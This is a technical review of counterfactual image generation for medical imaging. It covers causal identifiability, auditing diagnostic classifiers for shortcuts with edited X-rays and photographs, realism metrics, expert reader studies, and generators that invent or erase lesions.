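An edit that passed all three tests perfectly could still be wrong, because different causal models can fit the same data and give different counterfactuals.

Imagine that ventricle volume depends only on age and a noise term $u$ that follows the standard bell curve. The two models below use invented numbers:

| Age | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 + 5$u$ ml | 20 + 5$u$ ml |
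| 80 | 40 + 10$u$ ml | 40 − 10$u$ ml |

Both models predict that 80-year-olds have an average ventricular volume of 40 ml with a spread of 10 ml, because the bell curve is symmetric. No collection of scans from different people, however large, can distinguish the models. But for a 40-year-old with a volume of 25 ml, so $u$ = 1, model A predicts a volume of 50 ml at age 80, while model B predicts 30 ml.

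Models A and B both return 25 ml if the age stays at 40 or if the change in age is undone, so both have perfect composition and reversibility. They are also equally effective, since 30 ml and 50 ml are equally typical of an 80-year-old. Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove that any two methods that deliver the requested factors exactly get the same effectiveness score, whatever else they do to the image. Only scans of the same people at both ages could distinguish the two models.

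A counterfactual is identifiable if every model that fits the observed data gives the same result. For a single number such as ventricle volume, it is enough to assume that the volume rises with $u$ at every age. This assumption rules out model B and implies that someone with larger ventricles than their peers at 40 will also have larger ones at 80. It is plausible for healthy ageing but less so for patients whose diseases progress at different speeds.

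An image has thousands of numbers, so "rising" no longer has an obvious meaning. Giving every image exactly one code isn't enough. A model could apply the earlier 45-degree rotation to the codes of older patients only. It would still fit the data and could still be run backwards, but a young patient's distinctive features would turn into different ones with age.

### When the answer is unique

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) extends the idea of a rising function to images. Many functions turn random noise into the right distribution of images for a given set of factors. The method uses the one with the smallest average squared distance between each noise sample and the image it becomes. Yann Brenier's 1991 theorem guarantees that exactly one such function exists.

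In the ventricle example, the average squared distance between $u$ and the volume for 80-year-olds is 40² + 9² = 1,681 in model A and 40² + 11² = 1,721 in model B, so the rule selects model A. The rule also excludes the 45-degree rotation, because rotating the code adds movement without changing the distribution.

The result depends on several conditions. The code must have as many dimensions as the image, its distribution must be fixed in advance, and it must be independent of the factors. The images for each set of factors must have a smooth, positive density over a convex region. The researchers suggest adding slight noise to the data to meet this condition. The causal graph must also be correct.

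These conditions give a unique answer, but that answer is correct only if the real process also moves the points as little as possible. There is no biological reason for ageing to minimise squared distances between pixels. The assumption is at least explicit, which is an improvement on generators whose answer depends on the network design and the random seed.

The paper also states that the map from actual to counterfactual images preserves the order of patients, and that this is important for fairness. In several dimensions, this means that the difference between two patients must point in broadly the same direction before and after the edit. The paper's conditions do not guarantee this. Suppose images and codes each have two coordinates. The mechanism turns a code $(u_1, u_2)$ into the image $(u_1, u_2/9)$ for young patients and $(u_1 + 0.9u_2, 0.9u_1 + u_2)$ for old patients. Both mechanisms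 meet the conditions. Two young patients whose images differ by (−4.5, 1) have codes that differ by (−4.5, 9) and counterfactuals that differ by (3.6, 4.95). The patient with the smaller first coordinate now has the larger one, and the two differences point in broadly opposite directions. The counterfactual is still unique, but the guarantee about order holds only in one dimension.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on a problem with known answers. Each data point lies on an ellipse at a given angle, and the model must predict where it would lie on the same ellipse at any other angle. An earlier method had an average error of 607% when the code was independent of the angle. Their flow with the least-movement rule had an error of 0.76%. An ordinary flow without the rule also did well with 50 steps, with an error of 2.3%. With only two steps, the error was 1.1% with the rule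 and 34% without it. The rule made the calculation more efficient, but this test gives only modest evidence that it is needed to get the right counterfactual.

They then edited X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, without classifier fine-tuning or guidance, and compared the results with those of an earlier hierarchical VAE. After disease edits, the AUC for predicting race differed from its value on real images by 0.6 percentage points for the flow and 16 for the VAE. The AUC on real images was 95%, so the 16-point difference must be a drop, meaning the VAE erased signs of race. The flow did slightly worse on age. The researchers warn that such scores are not evidence of causal validity.

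The rule is difficult to apply to images because each training batch must be large and contain only images with the same factor values, and few images share exactly the same age, sex, race and diagnosis. During training, the program pairs noise with images so as to minimise movement within each batch. Pairing across different factor values would tie the noise to the factors and break the independence that the theorem requires. The batches have to be large to approximate the true solution.

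The pixel-level flow in Xing and colleagues' comparison comes from this work. Its code predicted effusion with an AUC of 0.83, the worst result of the three models, so in their implementation the independence condition failed for the disease itself. RadCF has no guarantee of uniqueness, because it gives up exact inversion of the image to work on compressed images at higher resolution. Vishnubhatla and colleagues add that the guarantee can't be added after training. Inverting a pretrained generator yields a code that reproduces the image, but the least-movement condition has to be part of training.

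### Causes that nobody measured

All these methods normally assume no unmeasured confounders, meaning that nothing outside the graph influences both a factor and the rest of the image. Frailty could easily break this assumption. Frail patients are more likely to have their X-ray taken lying down, which gives an AP view, and may also have thinner muscles and weaker bones. If frailty is not in the records, the generator will learn thin muscles as an effect of the AP view. Changing a healthy patient's view from PA to AP would then make the patient look frail.

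The three soundness tests cannot detect this problem. Thin muscles accompany AP images in the data, so the edit looks realistic and the generator can reverse it without error. The problem could remain even if the code contained no information about the factors. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is probably false for real clinical data and that images and labels alone cannot test it. They present their images as counterfactuals relative to the fitted model, without guaranteeing that the images match what would have happened to the patient.

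De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove that identification is still possible with unmeasured confounding in some cases, all of which require extra measurements. In the first case, the records contain variables, such as a good frailty score, that block every path through the common causes. If these variables also shift the distribution of the code strongly enough, a generator that can be run backwards is sufficient. A similar result holds, under further conditions, when a factor affects the image only through a measured intermediate variable. The third case uses an instrumental variable, which influences the factor but has no other connection to the image, and here the least-movement rule is again necessary. The weekly schedule that decides which scanner is free might serve as an instrument for scanner type, as long as the hospital doesn't book its sickest patients on particular days.

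## Auditing diagnostic classifiers with edited images

To audit a diagnostic classifier, auditors change one factor in an image, run the classifier on both versions and record whether its output changes. If a diagnosis of effusion disappears when only the X-ray view has changed, the classifier relies on the view. This directly tests the last of the five claims behind a latent label, that the diagnostic model uses the factor. It is a more modest use of edited images than predicting how a patient would have looked.

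Müller and Berens exposed shortcuts with a test set in which the usual correlation was reversed. A hospital may have too few patients with the rare combinations to build such a set, and edited images could be used instead. But conclusions drawn from edited images hold only if the editing changes nothing else that affects the classifier's output.

### Planting a shortcut

The cleanest way to test an audit is to plant a shortcut and check whether the audit finds it. Xing and colleagues did this with RadCF. They selected ten training sets in which effusions were increasingly concentrated in PA images. Effusions appeared in 9.9% of AP images and 17.9% of PA images in the least biased set, compared with 0.6% and 81.0% in the most biased. They trained classifiers on each set and used RadCF to switch the view of every test image.

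The share of predictions that flipped rose from 11% to 47% as the planted link grew stronger. As a control, the researchers mirrored, slightly shifted or recoloured the original images. The share of predictions flipped by these changes stayed flat, so the biased classifiers had not simply become more sensitive to image changes in general.

Over the same ten levels, the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, and Xing and colleagues conclude that accuracy metrics do not reveal the shortcut, which overstates the result a little. If the test images had been selected like the most biased training set, the view alone would have predicted effusion with an AUC of about 0.96, and a classifier that relied on it should have scored far above 0.72. The link between view and effusion was therefore probably much weaker in the test images, and the falling AUC was itself a warning. But a developer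 with only the biased data has no unbiased classifier for comparison, and could easily take an AUC of 0.72 to mean that effusions are hard to see.

In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) added a much cruder feature, a black dot, to the middle of chest X-rays. They report adding it to 90% of the images with pneumonia, but the counts in their table give 78%. About 10% of the healthy images also had the dot. They trained one classifier normally and another with Group-DRO, a method that treats each combination of dot and disease as a separate group, so that good results on the common combinations can't hide failures on the rare ones. For each classifier, they then trained a generator to turn images of sick patients into healthy ones and vice versa.

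With the ordinary classifier, the edits removed the dot and left the lungs mostly unchanged. In one healthy patient whose image had a dot, the edit towards "sick" made the dot bigger. With the Group-DRO classifier, the edits changed the lungs.

The usual scores for edited images did not distinguish these cases, because both sets of edits stayed close to the originals and changed the classifier's output by about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the researchers trained a separate network to detect the dot and measured how much its output changed between the original and the edited image. The average change was 0.80 for the ordinary classifier and 0.12 for Group-DRO. A second experiment replaced the dot with real medical devices and pneumonia with effusion, and the average change was 0.76 for the ordinary classifier and 0.22 for Group-DRO. The device detector was less reliable than the dot detector,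 with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 1.0.

Someone has to suspect the cue before this score can be computed, because the detector must be trained to find it. A reader who had never heard of the dot would still have noticed it disappearing in the edited images.

### Training on edited images

Adding edited images to the training set might remove a shortcut that such edits can expose. In Xing and colleagues' most biased set, 695 of 5,904 images showed an effusion, and 664 of those were PA. If every image were given an edited copy with the other view and the same diagnosis, each view would have 5,904 images, 695 of them with an effusion, and the view would no longer predict whether an image shows an effusion.

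These are the results under the strongest bias:

| Training | AUC, real images | AUC, images with the view switched | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 0.70 | 0.53 | 59% |
| Rare combinations repeated | 0.73 | 0.58 | 47% |
| Random crops, rotations and colour changes | 0.71 | 0.53 | 66% |
| Edited copies added | 0.71 | 0.68 | 12% |

(The untreated rate here is 59%, not the 47% of the audit above. It varied a great deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.)

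The fall from 59% to 12% is large, but both columns in which edited copies clearly do better were measured on edited images. A classifier trained on RadCF's images may only have learned to handle those images. Xing and colleagues recognized this risk and, according to their appendix, used one version of RadCF for training and another for the audit, but their main text names the same version for both. Even if the appendix is right, the two versions share a design and apparently a pretrained model, so they may well edit images in similar ways.

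The AUC on real images hardly changed. The reported difference between the AUC on AP images and on PA images fell from 0.084 to 0.071. This difference is weak evidence either way, because all images in each group have the same view, so a classifier that adds a fixed amount for the view still ranks the patients within that group the same way. The error rate on real AP images with an effusion, the combination that the bias makes rare, would be a better test.

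Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, evaluated on real, unbiased images. They linked effusion to sex in a set of chest X-rays. At a bias of 0.9, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. They trained generators on the biased data, added one synthetic image for each real one, with the proportions reversed in the synthetic images, and trained a new classifier on the mixture.

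They compared three ways of choosing the factor values for a synthetic image. The first changes the requested factor and holds the rest fixed. The second lets every correlated factor change too, in whichever direction. The third follows a causal graph, so that a change in age can alter effusion and lung volume but a change in effusion can't alter age. With labels for every image, causal edits gave these results:

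| Bias | AUC without synthetic images | AUC with causal edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no link) | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| 0.8 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| 0.9 | 85.1 | 85.0 |
| 0.95 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| 1.0 (perfect link) | 50.3 | 52.7 |

(The AUC is multiplied by 100.)

The gains are small, and the method fails almost completely when sex and effusion are perfectly linked in the training data. A generator trained only on images of healthy men and of women with effusions cannot learn which differences are due to sex and which to fluid, and the classifier it is supposed to correct cannot either, for the same reason.

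The method helped more when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels and no link between sex and effusion, new images from the causal generator raised the AUC from 78.3 to 87.2. Much of the benefit in that setting must therefore come from having more usable training data rather than from removing a bias. New images also tended to work better there than edits of existing ones, which Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to the new images' greater variety.

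Following the causal graph made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over all settings, causal edits scored 81.7, edits based on plain correlations scored 81.5, and edits that held everything else fixed scored 79.8. The causal graph mattered more for fairness between age groups. When the generator treated the link between age and effusion as working in both directions, making a patient healthy also tended to make the patient younger, which unintentionally strengthened the correlation between the two. But a wrong graph hurts performance. In a test on coloured digits, reversing the graph's arrows made the causal method do as badly as the worse of the two alternatives in every comparison.

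### Averaging over many edits

The flip rate, or how often editing an image changes the diagnosis, is only part of what an audit can measure. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) made 16 versions of each chest X-ray, combining two sexes with eight ages from 20 to 90. They recorded the flip rate, how much the predicted probability varied, and the classifier's average error over all the versions.

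They then made classifiers progressively more biased in three ways and checked whether each error measure rose at each step. On average, the error on real images rose in 6.3 of the nine steps, and the error over the edited versions rose in 8.7. One of the three biases is a weak test of the images because it adds a fixed amount to the classifier's score for every patient recorded as female, whatever the X-ray looks like.

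The scores are more useful for ranking classifiers than for assessing a single one. When the researchers trained on one hospital's images and tested on another's, the flip rate was 14.3% for the classifier with no planted bias, 15.8% with the strongest sex bias and 17.4% with the strongest age bias. A flip rate of 15% for a single commercial product would not show which of these classifiers it resembled. The classifier with no planted bias also had a higher error on edited images than on real ones (0.59 compared with 0.44), either because it is sensitive to age and sex or because the editing damages the images.

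Age is also an awkward choice of nuisance variable because the other paper by Ibrahim and colleagues treats it as a cause of effusion. It may be clinically sound for a classifier to give ambiguous signs of fluid more weight in a 90-year-old than in a 20-year-old, but the audit would count this as instability.

### Three audits of existing classifiers

In a 2024 study in *eBioMedicine*, Lang and colleagues looked for whatever features their classifiers used, rather than for a planted shortcut that the auditors already knew about. They examined eight prediction tasks on photographs of the retina and outer eye and on chest X-rays.

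The StylEx method trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with an encoder, and requires that the classifier respond to the rebuilt image as it did to the original. This requirement is meant to keep the generator from dropping details that affect the classifier's output but hardly change the picture. The program then raises and lowers each of the generator's internal style numbers in turn, decodes the image and runs the classifier again. It keeps the numbers that most often change the prediction by more than 0.15, and discards those that raise it in some patients and lower it in others.

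An ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist named what changed in each case, and the wider panel discussed why it might matter. Some of the changes they named served as positive controls. The cataract classifier responded to the spoke-shaped opacities that doctors look for, and the X-ray classifier responded to an enlarged left ventricle.

Others were surprising. A thick, pale ring around the cornea, which is common in old age, lowered the predicted chance of poorly controlled diabetes, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel suspected that this was due to how the data were collected. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were relatively healthy. The eyeliner that raised predictions of low haemoglobin also raised predictions of female sex, which is consistent with low haemoglobin being common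 in women of reproductive age.

The panel checked its interpretations mainly against the medical literature, which can show that an explanation is plausible but not that the classifier uses the named feature. Even the name given to a feature can be uncertain. The abstract links abnormal X-ray predictions to underexposed films, while the results section links them to overexposed, darker ones. The experts also saw some changes that they could not describe.

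*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* audited five programs that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps sold to consumers. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues published the study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. They trained ten generators, one for each program on each of two image collections.

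For every photograph, the generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The researchers compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original. That way, if the generator smooths the skin in every image it produces, the smoothing appears in both versions and doesn't show up as a difference between them. The researchers also changed the generator's training so that it would alter a feature only if this moved the classifier's output in the intended direction.

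Two dermatologists independently reviewed thousands of such images in random order, without knowing which version was which, and recorded the differences. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every program. It nearly always counted towards melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. The exception was a program called ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. ModelDerm had not been trained on such images. The programs also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that a classifier had wrongly associated hairiness with the likelihood of melanoma.

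DeGrave and colleagues caution that the number of pairs in which a feature differs is only a rough guide to its influence, because that number also depends on how common the feature is, how easily a dermatologist notices it and what the generator tends to draw. They also removed pairs that failed to produce the two intended predictions. This is reasonable for image quality, but an image may fail because the program relies on something the generator can't change.

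The third audit concerns classifiers that grade embryo images for fertility clinics, which choose embryos for transfer partly by appearance. DISCOVER, which Rotem and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, is a generator trained so that each latent number corresponds to one visual property that influences a classifier's grade. Experts name each property by looking at embryo images in which it has been exaggerated, and the team compared these names with existing measurements where there were any. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, Kritsotaki, Diamantidis and colleagues (2026) list adjustable latent factors of this kind among the newer approaches in their field. They also warn that researchers in the field often interpret explanations as biological causes although the data are observational, and that most studies are single-centre.

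### When the explanation comes from a second model

All these audits use one neural network to explain another. This is the main objection to generators in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, and the paper's experiments partly support it. After a GAN edited brain scans and skin photographs from "healthy" to "diseased", the edited images resembled each other much more than the originals did. The GAN had apparently learned to produce a standard image that the classifier would label diseased, regardless of the patient. Such an image reveals little about why the classifier labelled a particular patient healthy.

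An entangled edit can produce a false alarm. For example, a classifier might measure fluid on a scale from 0 to 1, report an effusion above 0.5 and ignore the view. If a generator changes the view from PA to AP but also mistakenly removes enough fluid to lower the measurement by 0.2, the classifier will stop reporting an effusion for patients who measured between 0.5 and 0.7. The auditor will then wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the view as a shortcut. This is a realistic worry for RadCF, given the 73% score for effusion status after its view edits. Entanglement alone could account for a flip rate of 11%.

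Entanglement can also make a flawed classifier appear sound. The text-guided editor that deleted a pacemaker while shrinking an enlarged heart would mislead an auditor testing a classifier that relies on pacemakers. Removing the pacemaker would change the prediction, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the heart.

An audit that uses edited images can miss a cue that the generator cannot draw. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.3 for fluid plus 0.7 for a small letter that radiographers place on films taken at the bedside, and a score above 0.5 counts as positive. An image with both scores 1.0. The generator's decoder blurs the letter away, so the rebuilt image scores 0.3 before any edit and still scores 0.3 after the view is changed. An auditor who compares the rebuilt image with the edited one sees no change and wrongly clears the classifier. An auditor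 who compares the original with the edited one sees the result flip from positive to negative and wrongly attributes this to the view instead of the missing letter.

In *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025) extend the latent shift described earlier to whole CT scans. They list both problems among the method's limits: some features may be tied to unrelated ones, and the decoder may be unable to change others. When they edited scans to make the lungs smaller, the lungs stopped shrinking at a certain size, probably because the decoder could not represent smaller ones. For scans with an effusion, the edits lowered the classifier's average output from 0.24 to 0.15, still above the 0.05 average for scans without one. The remaining difference could come from fluid that the edit failed to remove, since it changed at most 12 slices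 at a time, or from a cue that the decoder cannot render.

### Auditing without a generator

The paper that raises the objection also offers an alternative. A program called ReX covers parts of a diseased image in many combinations and finds a small set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis. To edit a scan classified as healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased scan and takes the brightness values of those pixels. It then gradually adjusts the brightness of a small patch of the healthy scan towards these values until the classifier changes its answer. If this fails, it tries a larger patch.

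The better of its two versions changed the classification of 85% of brain scans while keeping the edited image within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 from the original, and 67% of skin images within 0.48. The limit for skin images is loose, since it is above the error at which Vishnubhatla and colleagues' images often no longer showed the original brain.

These edits avoid distortion by a generator, and the user can restrict them to one part of the image. But a patch of altered pixels may flip a classifier without resembling any sign of disease, much like an adversarial attack. The researchers accept this because they want to expose the classifier's weaknesses, not simulate illness. For a clinician, though, learning that brightening certain pixels is enough to flip the classifier is closer to a heat map than to an explanation. It shows only where the classifier is sensitive, and latent methods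 were supposed to improve on that. A local patch also can't test a factor such as age or view, which affects the whole image.

### Checks on the generator's influence

The better reply is to keep the generator and test how much it contributes. One way is to change the classifier while holding the generator's design and data fixed, as Kumar and colleagues did with the black dot. Their edits removed the dot for one classifier and left it in place for the other, so the difference must come from the classifiers. The rise from 11% to 47% in the RadCF audit is convincing for the same reason, however one interprets the 11%.

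Auditors can also run the classifier on three images: the original, an unedited reconstruction from the generator, and the edited version. If the classifier's output changes between the original and the reconstruction, the generator has lost or added something that affects the classifier, and a changed output on the edited image can't be attributed to the edited factor. StylEx is trained to keep the classifier's output the same for the original and the reconstruction. Xing and colleagues used mirrored and recoloured originals as their control, which can't show what RadCF does to an image when no edit is requested.

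The strongest check is to confirm the finding on real images. Some cues can be tested without a generator, by brightening or darkening a real X-ray, or shifting the colour balance of a real photograph, and running the classifier again. The brightness test would also show which kind of exposure the X-ray classifier of Lang and colleagues responds to. To test the effect of the view, a hospital could look for patients who had both an AP and a PA image on the same day. In the black-dot study, the ordinary classifier did worse than Group-DRO on real patients with the rare combinations of dot and disease, as expected if it relied on the dot.

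Eyeliner is harder to test. Women who wear it may differ from those who don't in age, health or income, and these differences would again confound a comparison of existing photographs. The cleanest test would be to photograph the same women with and without eyeliner. Lang and colleagues leave such tests to later studies.

Real images can confirm a cue only after someone has identified it. For a cue that the generator never displayed, the main safeguard is to test the classifier on patients from elsewhere, where the cue may no longer accompany the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that none of their five programs performed satisfactorily on the one collection of skin images known not to overlap with any program's training data. They suggest that the collection's wider range of skin tones and its rare diseases may be responsible, but they cannot rule out other differences from the training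 images.

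## Realism tests and studies with clinicians

When a generator adds an effusion to a healthy patient's chest X-ray, a radiologist can ask whether the result looks like a real X-ray, whether the change is medically possible, with the fluid lying where it would collect in this patient's chest, and whether seeing the image leads to better decisions. The expert panels that audited diagnostic classifiers identified what had changed in edited images, but the audits did not measure whether the experts made better diagnoses afterwards. Most of the evidence concerns only how real the images look, and much of it comes from automatic scores.

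### What automatic scores miss

A low LPIPS means that an edit changed the image only slightly, but it may still have changed the wrong thing. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) point out in *M3-Score* that FID and KID don't score individual images, so nobody can use them to find a single scan that shows an impossible heart.

Such a scan also has little effect on the score for the whole set. For a single feature that the network measures, FID comes to

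$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and spread of the feature in real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the same for generated ones. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and spread 1. One generated image in 100 shows a heart so malformed that the feature is off by three standard deviations, and the other 99 are perfect. The generated mean is then 0.03 and the spread 1.044, so FID is 0.0028. A slight brightening of every image that shifted the feature by a tenth of a standard deviation would give 0.01, more than three times as much.

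Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, tested for this kind of insensitivity on real brain MRI. They blurred the edges of tumours and, separately, distorted the brightness inside them. FID, KID and LPIPS hardly changed. The estimated quality of a program's tumour outlines fell from 0.948 to 0.845 with the strongest blurring and to 0.881 with the strongest distortion. A second network made these estimates, so they are uncertain too. Nishankar and colleagues altered patches of equal size inside tumours and in healthy tissue. A score built on the network behind FID responded almost equally to both, with a ratio of 1.05. Their own score, built on a network trained on radiology scans, responded 1.4 to 1.8 times more strongly to changes in the tumour than to changes in healthy tissue.

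In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) ranked 16 StyleGAN2 models with 11 different networks and compared the rankings with the judgement of medical experts. Networks trained on everyday photographs ranked the models much as the experts did, while the rankings from medically trained networks were volatile. One medically trained network ranked a chest X-ray model first even though, according to a thoracic radiologist, several of the model's images had obviously distorted anatomy. Even the best agreement with the experts was modest. The researchers call a correlation of 0.475 with expert ratings significant, but its p-value of 0.064 is above the threshold of 0.05 they had set for correlations.

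*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) replaces the network with computed descriptions of texture and brightness. For synthetic breast images, smaller distances went with better ratings from three radiologists. The correlation was about −0.65, which accounts for about 40% of the variation in the ratings. The choice of network can also determine whether a score distinguishes models at all. In *CheXGenBench* (2025), five generators of chest X-rays all had an FID of 0.001 with one network, but their FIDs ranged from 54 to 122 with another.

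When a model generates hearts or ageing brains, checking against anatomy matters more than checking against opinions about quality. In *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026) trained 27 generators of lung CT scans and measured how much lung, heart and aorta volumes differed between generated and real scans. Fréchet inception distance (FID) explained between 0.1% and 12% of the variation in these differences across generators, depending on the organ. The team also added known faults to real images, in 233 settings, and no score detected all of them.

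A generator can also get a good FID by copying its training scans. A detector flagged 625 of the 800 scans from the CT generator with the best FID as likely copies, compared with 374 for the generator whose autoencoder reconstructed images most accurately. A copied scan looks real and has plausible anatomy, but it shows a patient from the training set.

### Asking experts to spot the fakes

The usual alternative is to ask experts to tell real images from generated ones in a mixed set. Woodland and colleagues also did this, having five specialists each judge ten real and ten generated images per model. For the chest X-ray model that produced distorted anatomy, the specialists mistook 48% of the generated images for real and 58% of the real images for generated, which is no better than guessing. The thoracic radiologist who noticed the distortions had seen 35 of the model's images. A model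 can therefore pass this test because the readers lack the right specialty or see too few images.

Vats, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) tested the realism of StyleGAN2 images of the gut in *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images*, the study that supported their named directions for ulcers and polyps. Eight experts with 3 to 36 years of experience correctly judged whether images were real or fake about 53% of the time, and only one did significantly better than chance, at 58%. They agreed poorly about which images were fake, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

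Six of the experts also ranked sets of four images, two real and two generated, by how real they looked. They put a generated image first in 63.5% of the sets, compared with the 50% expected from random ranking. The rate for individual experts ranged from 30% to 81%. Perhaps some preferred clean, typical images, which a generator may produce more reliably than a camera moving through the bowel.

In another task, which tested medical plausibility more directly, Vats and colleagues made 22 series of five images by moving along disease directions in the latent space. They asked six experts how likely they would be to meet each progression in practice. The average rating was 3.68 out of 5, between "neutral" and "likely". There were no real progressions to include for comparison, so this rating has no baseline. The generator was also trained on images of different patients, with no series showing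 one patient's disease develop. Like the two models of ventricle growth that fitted the same data, it could produce a believable sequence that no individual patient follows. Some experts also consistently rated the same images as more severe than other experts did.

Average accuracy can understate how easy edited scans are to spot. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* reports that five ophthalmologists distinguished real from edited OCT scans of the retina with an average accuracy of 76.6%. Two of them reached 98% and 94% by looking at the choroid and the vitreous, the tissue behind the retina and the gel in front of it. All five found the retinal layers highly realistic. Flaws in the choroid and vitreous may not matter in a study of how the retinal layers age, but they would matter a great deal for a classifier that had learned to use those regions.

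In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model guided by a disease classifier to edit retinal photographs and OCT scans. Experts could not distinguish the edited photographs from real ones, but they identified edited OCT scans more often than chance. They also recognized the intended disease in the edited photographs about as well as in real ones. This is better evidence than realism alone, because an edit that only exploited a weakness of the classifier would not have looked like disease to a doctor. However, the photographs measured only 224 × 224 pixels, so they could show little of the fine detail that might have revealed the edits.

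### One radiologist and 100 mammograms

*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* describes a diffusion model that erases lesions. The researchers trained it only on healthy mammograms, cut out the box around each annotated lesion, and used the model to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. In a blind test, a radiologist rated 70 of these images and 30 real healthy mammograms on two five-point scales.

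Both groups mostly received a 2 or 3 for the realism of the whole image and a 3 or 4 for how healthy the tissue in the box looked. The edited images scored slightly lower on both scales.

Surprisingly, real mammograms scored only 2 or 3 for realism. The radiologist complained of low contrast, unrealistic soft tissue and cropped breasts in the original collection. An edited image can therefore match the real ones without looking convincing. Rating the whole image is also a lenient test, because the method leaves the tissue outside the box unchanged. This unchanged tissue also dilutes the effect of the edits on FID, which was 10.1 for whole images and 37.7 for the edited patches alone, although FIDs at different scales are not strictly comparable.

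With only one reader, the study cannot show how much radiologists would differ from each other. The sample is also small. If ratings typically vary by about one point, comparing 70 images with 30 measures the difference between their averages only to within about 0.4 points. The study can therefore rule out fakes that an expert would spot at a glance, but not a modest loss of realism.

Six radiologists rated another 100 edited images, with two or three assessing each image. Some images received top marks from all three of their reviewers. Ratings were lower for images with larger erased lesions, presumably because the model had to generate more tissue. The set contained no real mammograms, so it is unclear how much lower the ratings were than real images would have received.

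### Invented and erased lesions

A generator can also add or remove disease when no one intends it to. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, using programs that convert one type of brain MRI (FLAIR) into another (T1). A tumour visible in the FLAIR image should still be there in the T1 image.

One of the programs was a CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections of images. Half of the FLAIR slices showed a tumour. The researchers varied the share of tumours among the T1 slices from 0% to 100% and trained a new model for each of 11 mixtures. When no real T1 slice has a tumour, the discriminator can easily reject any generated slice that has one, so the generator lowers its loss by painting healthy tissue over tumours. When every T1 slice has a tumour, the same pressure leads it to add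 tumours to healthy brains. As the share of tumours in the training set rose, a classifier found tumours in more and more of the converted slices, although the test slices stayed the same. (This pseudo-oracle was right only 80% of the time, but the tumours are also plain to see in the printed examples.)

A safeguard in CycleGAN training is meant to ensure that converting an image back restores the original. The generator can still remove a tumour, because it can encode the missing tumour elsewhere in the image. An edit could therefore erase a lesion from view and still do well on the reversibility test for counterfactual images.

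The researchers also trained models on matched pairs of FLAIR and T1 slices. A GAN that compared each result with its source changed the apparent diagnosis less than CycleGAN did. A model trained only to reduce the error in each pixel, without a discriminator, was the most consistent, but it too failed to reproduce tumours when its training data contained none. The mixtures were deliberately extreme and the MRI scans were simulated, so the experiment shows how the error arises but doesn't measure how often it would occur in a hospital.

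The researchers who built the mammography model use the same effect deliberately to make extra training images for a classifier. They trained the model only on images of healthy breasts, so it fills every gap with healthy tissue. If a hospital used such a model to repair poor mammograms before a radiologist read them, the model might erase a cancer from the image.

Cohen, Luck and Honari advise against giving converted images to doctors for diagnosis without a way to verify the conversion. A doctor who sees a blurred area can tell that information is missing and order another scan, but sharp, healthy-looking tissue gives no sign of a problem. This argument is plausible, but none of these studies compared how often blurred and sharp errors mislead doctors. Viewing a latent traversal is safer for a clinician than reading a converted scan, as long as the original image stays on the screen beside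 the traversal.

### Confidence in right and wrong predictions

Cohen and colleagues' reader study for *Gifsplanation* comes closer to measuring an effect on decisions. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, reviewed 240 positive predictions, 40 for each of six findings. Half of the predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw each prediction twice, once with three kinds of heat map and once with an animated latent traversal, in which the features behind the prediction faded from the X-ray. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. A useful explanation would raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones.

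The table shows how much the radiologists' average confidence changed when they saw the animation instead of the heat maps. The figures for single findings come from a follow-up abstract, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023).

| Finding | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

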